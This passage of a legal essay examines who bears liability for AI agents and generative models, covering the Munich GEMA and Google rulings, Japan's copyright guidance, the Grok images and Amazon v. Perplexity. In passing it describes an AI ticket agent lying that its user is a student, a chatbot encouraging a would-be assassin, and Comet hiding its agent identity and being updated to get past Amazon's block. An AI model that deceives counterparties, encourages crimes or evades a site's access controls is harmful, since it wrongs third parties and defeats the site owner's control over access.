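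The problem is more serious for wrongs that require intent. Suppose the ticket agent tells the seller its user is a student, because only the student price is below $100. The user is not a student, did not suggest the lie and does not know about it. Fraud requires someone to make a false statement knowing it is false, or without caring whether it is true. The software produced the statement but cannot have a guilty mind in law, and neither the user nor the deployer's staff knew about the lie. So there is no fraud for the deployer to have aided, although that could change if the user discovers the lie and uses the tickets anyway.

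Criminal law has long answered part of this question by treating a person who commits a crime through an "innocent agent" as the offender. If someone gives a parcel of poison to an unsuspecting courier, the courier is the innocent agent and the sender is treated as the poisoner. Likewise, a user who tells an AI agent to commit fraud is the principal offender even though the software lacks intent, and anyone who deliberately helps can be an accessory.

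The innocent agent principle does not work when nobody behind the act had the necessary intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. A user sets a lawful goal, the agent pursues it by committing a crime, and a hired worker unknowingly carries out part of the plan. The worker is innocent, the user did not intend a crime, and the software cannot be guilty. Krook separately considers an anonymous user who may have intended the crime but whose intent nobody can prove.

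There can also be a primary wrongdoer but no accessory. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and the judge found that its encouraging replies were part of the reason he went ahead. Under English law, even a few words can make someone an accessory if that person means them to encourage the crime, so Krook thinks a human in the chatbot's place would probably have been guilty. The chatbot could not be guilty, and the judge did not focus on the company that offered it.

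It may be right that nobody is guilty of fraud when nobody meant to deceive anyone. But the ticket seller has still lost money and may have a claim in negligence, which doesn't require a primary wrongdoer. In American copyright cases, the company's lack of intent is now a more common obstacle than the lack of a primary wrongdoer. Even when a user has plainly infringed, a contributory claim fails unless the company intended the infringement, and most companies that sell general-purpose agents will be able to show that they did not.

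## Who is responsible for what a generative model produces on request?

Courts had to decide who legally counted as the actor behind AI-generated text, music and pictures before many people were using agents to buy things. AI companies usually argue that the user made the output by asking for it. In the United States, this defence has become more important since *Cox*, because it is now hard to hold a company contributorily liable for copies its users made.

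The answers so far differ from the pattern in the television cases. Japan's official guidance starts with the user, although Japanese courts have often named the operator as responsible. A Munich court, by contrast, named the company three times between November 2025 and July 2026.

### Japan's guidance

A legal subcommittee that advises Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, completed the *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* on 15 March 2024, after seven meetings and a public consultation that drew 24,938 responses. The document is not legally binding, and the subcommittee expects to review its views as court decisions accumulate, as it explains on the cover of the Japanese text, *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024).

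A work infringes copyright in Japan only if it is similar to an earlier work and depends on it. An illustrator who draws the same cat as someone else without having seen the other drawing does not infringe. Someone who uses an image generator may not have seen the original either, but the model may have been trained on it. A government committee discussed this difficulty in 2017. The person who uses a model is often not the person who trained it, but if courts never found dependence in such cases, people could copy works through an AI and escape liability.

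Ueno (2024), who was a member of the subcommittee, explains in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that it chose to presume an output depends on a work whenever the model had learned from that work, so the user can be the infringer without knowing that the original exists. The user may rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards stop the model from reproducing what it learned, but usually only the developer will have that evidence. The rule is somewhat less harsh in practice because a Japanese claimant must prove intent or negligence to obtain damages, though not to obtain an injunction.

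The subcommittee did not let companies off entirely. The user is ordinarily the actor because the user physically generates the output, but a court can attribute the act to the developer or deployer, using the reasoning that grew out of the karaoke rule. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, list two circumstances that make this more likely:

1. A particular generative AI produces infringing output very frequently.
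2. The business knows that its system is likely to produce output similar to existing works, but takes no measures to prevent it.

Preventive measures make a company less likely to count as the actor. Under the General Understanding, a company whose system does not often produce infringing output is unlikely to be the actor, even if a user deliberately prompts the system to imitate an existing work and succeeds.

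Both circumstances are closer to the *Winny* test of widespread misuse that the programmer knew about, and neither concerns management or profit. Prosecutors in that case accused Isamu Kaneko only of helping infringers, but under the guidance, similar facts can make an AI company the infringer itself.

Companies can reduce their risk by installing filters, which is presumably what the subcommittee wanted. But the subcommittee gave no figure for "frequently" and did not explain what to measure. A model might draw a famous cartoon character almost every time a user names that character, and still infringe in only a tiny fraction of its total output.

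The subcommittee also had to consider why infringing output was frequent. Japan's exception for data analysis does not cover training meant to let people enjoy the original works, and frequent infringing output may be evidence of that purpose. According to National Law Review, however, the draft guidance did not allow that purpose to be presumed if the output was frequent because users kept requesting it.

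#### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Yomiuri sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025, and two other Japanese newspapers, Nikkei and Asahi, followed on 26 August. Perplexity's service searches the web and uses AI to write an answer from what it finds. Yomiuri alleged that the company had taken 119,467 of its articles between February and June that year, and claimed about ¥2.2 billion. Nikkei and Asahi claimed ¥2.2 billion each and said that Perplexity had ignored settings on their websites meant to keep automated programs out.

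The newspapers focused on Perplexity's own conduct, allegedly copying articles onto its servers and sending their text to users. This seems sensible, because a user who asks what parliament decided yesterday has not selected any article. Perplexity chooses where to look and feeds the text into its system, much as the company in *Rokuraku II* fed broadcasts into its recorders. Perplexity may have a better argument under a Japanese exception for search and analysis services. Ueno thinks the exception could cover answers written from search results, but only if the copied portions are minor and incidental.

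### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

The first of the Munich cases concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies after its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and then for the chorus or a verse. The chatbot did not search the web, so the words came from the model. According to SpaceDaily, OpenAI argued that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it.

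On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). German courts borrow from criminal law to decide who made an unlawful copy, and the court asked who controlled the act. It found that OpenAI did, because the company had selected the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the models' architecture and for their memorisation of the lyrics. It found that the user had merely triggered the copying by entering a prompt.

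The Munich judges treated OpenAI as the maker of even the copy in the temporary memory of the user's device. The user's ownership of the device made no difference to them, whereas the Australian court in the Optus case had given weight to who produced and kept the physical copy.

OpenAI compared its models to equipment that people use to make private copies. The comparison had some basis, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the users of an internet radio recorder as the people making the recordings. The Munich judges answered that the models were not recording devices. A recorder is empty until the customer chooses what to record, whereas the models contained the lyrics before anyone asked for them. The judges also rejected a comparison with online marketplaces, which do not design their sellers' offers. Because OpenAI itself made the copies, it could not rely on Germany's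 private-copying exception, which protects only natural persons.

The judges accepted that a company might lose control to a user who "provokes" the output, but thought that simple questions did not do this. They were fairly generous to GEMA here. For some of the tests, its lawyers had set up custom versions of ChatGPT with instructions describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could repeat them correctly and completely. Another court might decide that these instructions steered the output.

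An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

### A longer prompt: GEMA v. Suno

In GEMA's next case, against Suno, the same court faced a harder version of the question. Suno's music generator turns a written request into two recordings within seconds. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six songs, each with its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". The generator produced songs with music recognisably similar to the originals.

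Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reports that Suno argued GEMA alone was responsible, because GEMA's prompts were complex and deliberately aimed at infringing copyright. The argument had some force, since GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and by its own account had picked the clearest results for the court.

On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) nevertheless held that Suno had made the copies. GEMA had supplied words, but the claim was about music, and the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The judges did not think running the prompt repeatedly mattered, because each attempt was independent and the prompt never changed. They distinguished this from repeatedly revising a prompt to push the output towards a particular result.

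This explains convincingly why the music came from Suno's model. It explains less well what GEMA was doing, since someone who tries the same request 176 times evidently wants a particular result. The judges looked at what the prompts contained, and GEMA's purpose did not change their answer.

It also did not matter to the judges that infringement might be rare. Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so they thought its songs would reach the public even if only one attempt in 176 produced a close match. Under the Japanese guidance, a rate that low would help Suno.

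Suno also tried to treat the songs as its users' content by invoking the EU's Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of companies that store information provided by users. The judges held that Suno could not use this protection, because its own model had generated the songs and the open prompts had not determined their content. The judgment was not yet final when RAUE (2026), GEMA's law firm, announced it.

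### Google's search summaries

Another chamber of the Munich court had meanwhile considered statements that nobody had written. They appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown with its search results. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, two publishing companies obtained a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026, about five weeks after a hearing. The overviews had linked the companies to subscription scams and wrongly stated that they operated under changing names.

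German law normally treats a search engine as an "indirect interferer" when it lists other people's pages, so it has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the judges held Google directly liable because an overview combines its sources into new statements that may appear in none of them. They also saw no reason to give overviews the special treatment that search engines get, because the web would be unusable without search engines, but people can navigate it without a generated summary.

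Google replied that users could check the linked sources. The judges did not accept that this removed its liability, because an overview reads like a complete answer. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, the judges compared an overview to a newspaper teaser, which readers can understand without opening the article and for which the publisher is liable. They also said the feature would be much less useful if people generally regarded it as unreliable.

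The judges were concerned that the publishers would otherwise have had no effective claim against anyone. The websites cited in the overview had not made the false statements, and under the rules for search engines Google would have been liable only for obvious violations. Japanese courts had a similar reason for naming the operator as the actor in the karaoke cases, where rightholders had no other effective claim.

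Vetrugno reads the decision broadly and thinks that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output. He cites three other German decisions that support this view, from Frankfurt on competition law, Hamburg on a chatbot's fabrication, and Hamm on unfair competition. His conclusion is plausible when the system itself adds false statements, but much less certain when a user gives a chatbot a lie about a neighbour and asks for a convincing article.

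The Munich decision is also only a preliminary injunction, and Security Management reported that Google would appeal. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore address the broader question first.

### Britain and the United States

British courts have considered the question only indirectly. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court decided in November 2025, the photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim about the generator's output during the trial, so the judge, Joanna Smith, did not have to decide who makes an infringing picture.

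The judge had to decide whether Stability or its users were using Getty's trade marks, because some early versions of the model produced images with distorted copies of Getty's watermarks. Stability argued that the users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The judge disagreed, since users had not asked for a watermark. It appeared because the training pictures contained watermarks, and Stability was the one that could have filtered them out. She found only limited infringement, and saw no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with the later models. She later allowed Getty to appeal on a different point: whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy.

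In the United States, direct copyright infringement requires volitional conduct, meaning that the infringer's own conduct must cause the copying. An AI company can argue that its conduct does not meet this requirement. *Cablevision* supports that argument, but the customer in that case had chosen a particular programme. Someone who asks an image generator for "a cheerful plumber in a red cap" may receive a picture of Nintendo's Mario without having named him, so it is difficult to say that this user selected the work.

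American companies have also accused claimants of provoking the output. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had repeated, OpenAI said in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and misleading prompts to get that output. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper proceed with its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users, because the newspaper had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or had reason to know of the infringement. Since *Cox*, such knowledge is no longer enough, so similar claimants have to rely more on direct infringement, for which volition matters.

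The early ruling in the film studios' case against MiniMax does not settle whether MiniMax or its users made the pictures.

The Munich judges gave their view of American law in the Suno case, since Suno had trained its model in the United States. They thought Suno would be a direct infringer there too, because it was responsible for the training data, the architecture and the training, and the prompts were open-ended. An American judge is unlikely to give this view much weight, because the Munich judges dealt with the point in only a few paragraphs of their discussion of fair use and did not mention *Cablevision*. They also described Suno's role as a "material contribution", a phrase that American courts had used for contributory infringement.

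### The Grok images

In the dispute over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, users explicitly asked for the harmful output. From late December 2025, people replied to photographs of women on X and told Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered images publicly, and some of them showed children.

In early January 2026, X held users responsible, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But someone who uploads illegal content already has it, whereas a person who prompted Grok had only a photograph and an instruction, and xAI's model generated the content.

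The authorities mainly pursued the companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her, arguing that Grok was defectively designed. xAI responded by suing her for breaking its terms of service, which required her to bring any claim in Texas.

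X limited the image feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This makes it hard to argue that only users could decide what Grok produced. But the investigations do not show that the law treats xAI as the maker of the pictures. The British and European rules require platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, and a platform can break them no matter who created the content. St. Clair's defective-design claim also concerned what xAI had built, so she did not need to prove that xAI made each image.

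In English criminal law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and a separate offence to request one. A prosecutor therefore does not have to persuade a court that typing an instruction into a generative tool amounts to creating the image. The user can be guilty, and a regulator can act against the company that provides the tool for its own failures.

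### How much the prompt matters

A bare request and a detailed prompt can lead to different answers, but the length of the prompt is a poor guide. In the Munich and London cases, the judges were mainly interested in where the unlawful part of the output had come from:

| Case or guidance | What the user supplied | What the system added | Who was the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Song titles and simple questions | The lyrics | OpenAI |
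| GEMA v. Suno | Lyrics, title and style | The music | Suno |
| Google's AI Overviews | A search query | False statements about the publishers | Google |
| Getty v. Stability | A description of a picture | The watermark | Stability |
| Japan's General Understanding | A prompt intended to imitate a work, on a system that rarely infringes | The imitation | Normally the user |

One song can contain material from both the user and the company, and a court may have to consider the two separately. Suno's case is the most useful example. If the lyricists had sued over the words in the same recordings, Suno could have said that GEMA typed them in, and its argument that the user was responsible would have been much stronger.

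The Japanese guidance differs because it also considers the user's intent. A user who sets out to copy a work is likely to remain the only actor if the company has taken reasonable precautions. The Munich judges might reach the same result by finding that the user had provoked the output, but they did not find this in either GEMA case. It is unclear whether naming a famous character and asking for an exact copy would be enough, or the user would have to describe the picture in detail or upload it.

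Two Chinese judgments about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, suggest that a provider's liability may depend on whether users supply the protected character themselves. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website directly liable for generating pictures of Ultraman when a user asked for them by name. Later that year the Hangzhou Internet Court considered a platform whose users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models to reproduce him. It held the platform liable only for contributing to its users' infringement.

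The Guangzhou court also examined whether the website had taken reasonable care, for example by warning users and giving rightholders a way to complain. Wu (呉, 2025), in *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察*, discusses Chinese case law on Ultraman images and argues that a provider that neglects its duty of care should be the responsible party in Japan too. That rule would give companies a clearer incentive to take care than the guidance does, because a claimant would not have to prove that infringement was frequent. But it would also mix the question of whether a company acted carelessly with the question of whether the act was its own, which courts usually keep separate.

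The Guangzhou website bought access to a model that another company had trained. OpenAI, Suno and Google each developed and deployed their own models, and the judges in the two GEMA cases relied heavily on the fact that the companies had chosen the training data and were responsible for the architecture. A business that builds an agent on someone else's model chose neither, so it could argue that this reasoning makes the developer responsible, although the developer will usually know even less about what the user asked for.

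## Who acts when an agent uses a website for its user?

When an AI agent visits a website for its user, it mostly does what the user could have done by hand, such as searching, logging in and paying. The website's owner may still object, and a court then has to decide who entered the site. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held on 4 August 2026 that the user of a shopping assistant had probably entered Amazon's computers and the company behind the assistant probably had not. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

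Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to deal with hacking. It is mainly a criminal statute, but a business can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the business must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show that the access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The "protected" requirement is easy to meet, because it covers any computer used in interstate commerce.

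### How Comet reaches Amazon

Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find running shoes:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's request.
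3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then contacts Amazon again.

This process repeats until the task is finished. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so Amazon receives all the traffic from the customer's computer.

Amazon also found it hard to tell the Assistant from a human shopper. Browsers send websites a short piece of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown an AI agent was active and let Amazon block it. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reports that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves in this way.

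### From the first block to the injunction

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what happened next. On 19 August 2025, Amazon installed a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September to say that Comet's activities were unauthorized.

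Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter of 31 October to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. On 4 November, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. In the complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon compared Perplexity to any other intruder, except that its trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

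Perplexity responded publicly by accusing Amazon of bullying it. According to TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, the company wrote that software had long been a tool, like a wrench, but was now also becoming "labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". In court, its argument treated Comet more like a tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity argued that Comet's users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's servers. This was safer than describing Comet as an employee, because an employee who works through Perplexity's servers could easily look like Perplexity's employee rather than the user's.

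On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon was likely to win. According to Cooley, she reasoned that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access and that its customers' permission to use their accounts made no difference. Her short order treated it as fairly clear that Perplexity was the one gaining access. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) recalls that he had called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents.

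The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during the appeal, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. At the 11 June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon was relying on a statute that Congress passed decades before AI agents existed.

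### Why the Ninth Circuit named the user

Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, started with the meaning of "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had said that the word refers to entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database. The panel therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's system, either directly or by using the Assistant as its tool.

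Perplexity had not accessed the website directly, because its servers communicated only with the user's computer. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the judges relied on its brief for the technical details and said it described the system "most clearly".

The judges also rejected the idea that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant. In their view, the user accessed the computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry. The Assistant could not be the one that gained entry either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges wrote that the software, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

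The remark about tools, which has attracted the most attention, rules out the software as the actor, but nobody had much reason to think it was. The remark does not help a court choose between the user and Perplexity, since a tool can serve either or both. The judges based their choice on their view that screenshots and instructions gave Perplexity too small a part in the entry, and they said little about how large a part would have been enough.

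The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon had brought a civil claim, because the same words of the CFAA define the crime. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges were concerned about ordinary customers. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, people who asked the Assistant to shop there might be criminally liable for helping. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

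The judges treated the California claim the same way, but their reasoning here is harder to accept. The California statute also forbids "causing to be accessed" a computer without permission, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. The judges acknowledged that this might be broader than the CFAA, but said the user was still the one who had accessed the site or caused the access. Yet when Perplexity's servers send the Assistant a command to click on a link, they cause the browser to send Amazon a request. The user's original instruction is also a cause, and the word "causing" does not require a court to pick only one.

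Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product and so spoil the experience of shopping on Amazon. The judges thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and said that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

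### The two Facebook cases

Amazon's claim had looked promising because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a service that logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords and caused messages to be sent there. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, but it continued. The court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after such a letter violates the CFAA.

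The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank. A customer may lend a friend the key to a safe deposit box, but if the friend arrives with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, he has no right to return just because he has the key. Amazon could argue much the same about Comet, since its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had banned it and Perplexity had sent it back with its identity hidden.

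The panel in *Amazon v. Perplexity* replied that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the judges in the earlier case assumed, without examining the point at length, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers. The systems also differed. Power Ventures' own systems caused the messages to appear on Facebook without first going through a user's machine, whereas the panel thought that Perplexity's user was the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity giving directions remotely.

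The other case, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), came from a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data from its users' Facebook pages. One version took only what Meta had already sent to the user's browser, and the court held that this version did not access Meta's servers. The panel conceded that the Assistant does more, because its searches and clicks cause new requests to Amazon.

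Comet therefore fell between the two cases, and the judges placed it closer to BrandTotal because Perplexity's servers did not contact the website. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that AI companies avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. For Amazon, though, the difference is slight, because an agent it has banned is using customers' accounts either way.

### Amazon's best case

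On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, including before a larger panel of judges. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong, and that the ruling weakened their power to decide which agents may access their sites. It also accused the original panel of refusing to follow an earlier Ninth Circuit decision.

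The first argument has considerable merit. A shop that admits millions of customers cannot inspect their computers, and the customers may know little about the agents they have installed. If a faulty agent placed thousands of wrong orders, Amazon would have to deal with the cancellations. Amazon's spokesperson later compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

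Amazon was also right that Perplexity's servers played an active part, since they determined each step the Assistant took, including in the password-protected parts of the site. A typical user had only asked for a product, such as shoes. Of the two possible actors, only Perplexity clearly knew about the ban. It received the warnings, decided how its browser would identify itself, and released the update in August 2025.

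These facts would weigh heavily in deciding who behaved badly, but the panel was asking who entered, and Perplexity could have behaved badly without entering anything. Separating the two questions is reasonable in a criminal statute, though it means that evading the barrier, perhaps the worst thing Amazon alleged, had no effect on who counted as having access.

On procedure, Amazon argued that the appeal judges should have deferred to Judge Chesney. An appeals court may overturn a preliminary injunction only for an abuse of discretion, and Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reports that Amazon complained the panel had applied the wrong standard. The argument is stronger if "Perplexity accessed Amazon" is a finding of fact. But neither side seriously disputed in the appeal how the screenshots and instructions travelled, and whether that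 counts as "access" is mostly a question of law, which appeal judges decide without deferring to the trial judge.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the judges left open

Amazon lost the injunction, but the panel sent the case back to the trial court. It had assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort.

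A different agent design could change the result even under the CFAA. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability if a company exercises more control over its agent, or if its servers communicate directly with the website. Greater autonomy might also matter. A user who asks for a specific pair of shoes and watches the Assistant find them is plausibly the person visiting Amazon, but that description is less natural if the agent decides on its own to visit Amazon while the user is asleep.

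Contract law may be more useful to website owners. In a footnote, the judges said that their decision did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company that won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public information from LinkedIn probably did not violate the CFAA. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

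Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, it could also reopen the question of access, because the appeal depended on how the system worked.

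#### Muse

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Meta had released Muse, a personal assistant that can shop for its users, earlier that month and had declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords or payment details, which it kept in secure storage.

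Muse may be harder for Meta to defend than Comet is for Perplexity. Deutscher reports that each user's copy runs in a virtual machine, a software-based computer isolated from the rest of Meta's infrastructure. If the agent also visits websites from there, its requests to Amazon come from Meta's equipment rather than the user's, and Meta lacks the fact that helped Perplexity most. Meta could argue that the virtual machine really belongs to the user, much as Maneki TV's customers owned the base stations on the company's premises. But the Japanese Supreme Court did not accept ownership as a defense in that case.

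### Cablevision and the ticket brokers

The law professor Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's article on Goldman's blog, thinks the dispute over Comet shows that courts still do not know who takes the legally significant actions online. In class, he asks his students who commits the infringement, if anyone does, when a person browses the web, and he uses *Cablevision* to discuss the question. In that case, the Second Circuit held that the customers had made the recordings, since they had pressed the button.

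Like *Cablevision*, the Ninth Circuit treated the company as the supplier of a system that the customer operates. Perplexity had a stronger argument than Cablevision in that its users had the browser on their own computers, while Cablevision housed the recorders itself. But Perplexity's argument was weaker in that its servers decided how to carry out the user's request and which pages to open, while Cablevision's system copied exactly the programme the customer had selected.

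Goldman's other comparison, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), supports the opposite conclusion. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy large numbers of scarce tickets. Goldman says the facts remain unclear, but he understands that the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG continued to help, for instance by routing their requests through many IP addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster succeeded against RMG on several legal theories.

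If users are the ones who enter a website, then perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Goldman also considers whether *RMG* instead shows how Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other grounds. He suggests that both cases and *Cablevision* might be consistent if a software company becomes the actor once it helps its users enough. But nobody knows how much help is enough, and he expects inconsistent judgments and expensive litigation until that is clear.

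RMG's continuing help is perhaps the closest match to what Amazon alleges. RMG and the company Amazon accuses are both said to have kept their customers' software working after a website tried to keep it out. The main difference is that, according to Goldman, RMG relayed the requests, so its equipment was part of the connection to Ticketmaster. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, that could be enough to make RMG the one with access.

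### The same facts under Rokuraku II

A Japanese court might give more weight to Perplexity's part. In *Rokuraku II*, the Supreme Court of Japan held that a company that feeds broadcasts into recorders under its control is the one making the recordings, even though its customers order them. No Japanese court has ruled on an agent like Comet, and *Rokuraku II* was about copying, so applying it to website access is an argument by analogy.

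The analogy first suggests that Perplexity is the actor. If a user types a request for running shoes and Perplexity's servers do not respond, the Assistant does nothing on Amazon. The servers also send instructions step by step during the visit, which is more than preparing an environment in which the user can act. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, the American judges wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. They treated the role of the servers as background, but under *Rokuraku II* it could be the main reason for naming Perplexity as the actor.

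The command is also weaker evidence that the user is the actor than it was in *Rokuraku II*. The television customers had named the programme they wanted, whereas Comet's users may let the Assistant choose the search terms, the pages and the product.

But in *Rokuraku II* the Japanese Supreme Court also required the company to manage and control the equipment. Comet runs on the user's computer, and the user can close it at any time. Amazon's pages arrive through the user's own Amazon account, so Perplexity supplies neither the pages nor the computer that requests them. The scholar Ryu prefers a narrower reading of the ruling, which limits it to services resembling a jukebox. On that reading, Perplexity would have a good chance of winning.

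Perplexity's possible argument that its users can shop on Amazon without it is weaker than it looks. The *Rokuraku II* customers could also have managed without that company's service, but they paid for it to save themselves trouble, and people use a shopping agent for a similar reason. *Dwango v. FC2* also shows that Japanese courts can attribute a result to a company even when part of the process happens on users' devices.

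The answer would therefore depend largely on which act the law forbids. If it forbids entering a computer, what matters is the contact with that computer, which the user's browser and account make. If it forbids copying, and Amazon complained about the screenshots of its pages that end up on Perplexity's servers, a Japanese court could much more easily name Perplexity as the actor. Japan's statute on unauthorized computer access would probably give Amazon little help with a claim about entry, since it exempts people who use a login with the account holder's consent.

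The two approaches differ most for products built like Comet:

| Design of the agent | Ninth Circuit's approach | *Rokuraku II* by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and model both run on the user's computer | User | Probably the user |
| Browser runs on the user's computer, company's servers choose each step (Comet) | User | Arguable, because the company supplies an essential step but does not control the browser |
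| Browser and model both run on the company's servers | Possibly the company | Probably the company |

A deployer can improve its legal position under both approaches by running the browser on the user's computer instead of its own servers, but this helps more in California than it would in Tokyo.

### What the label costs users

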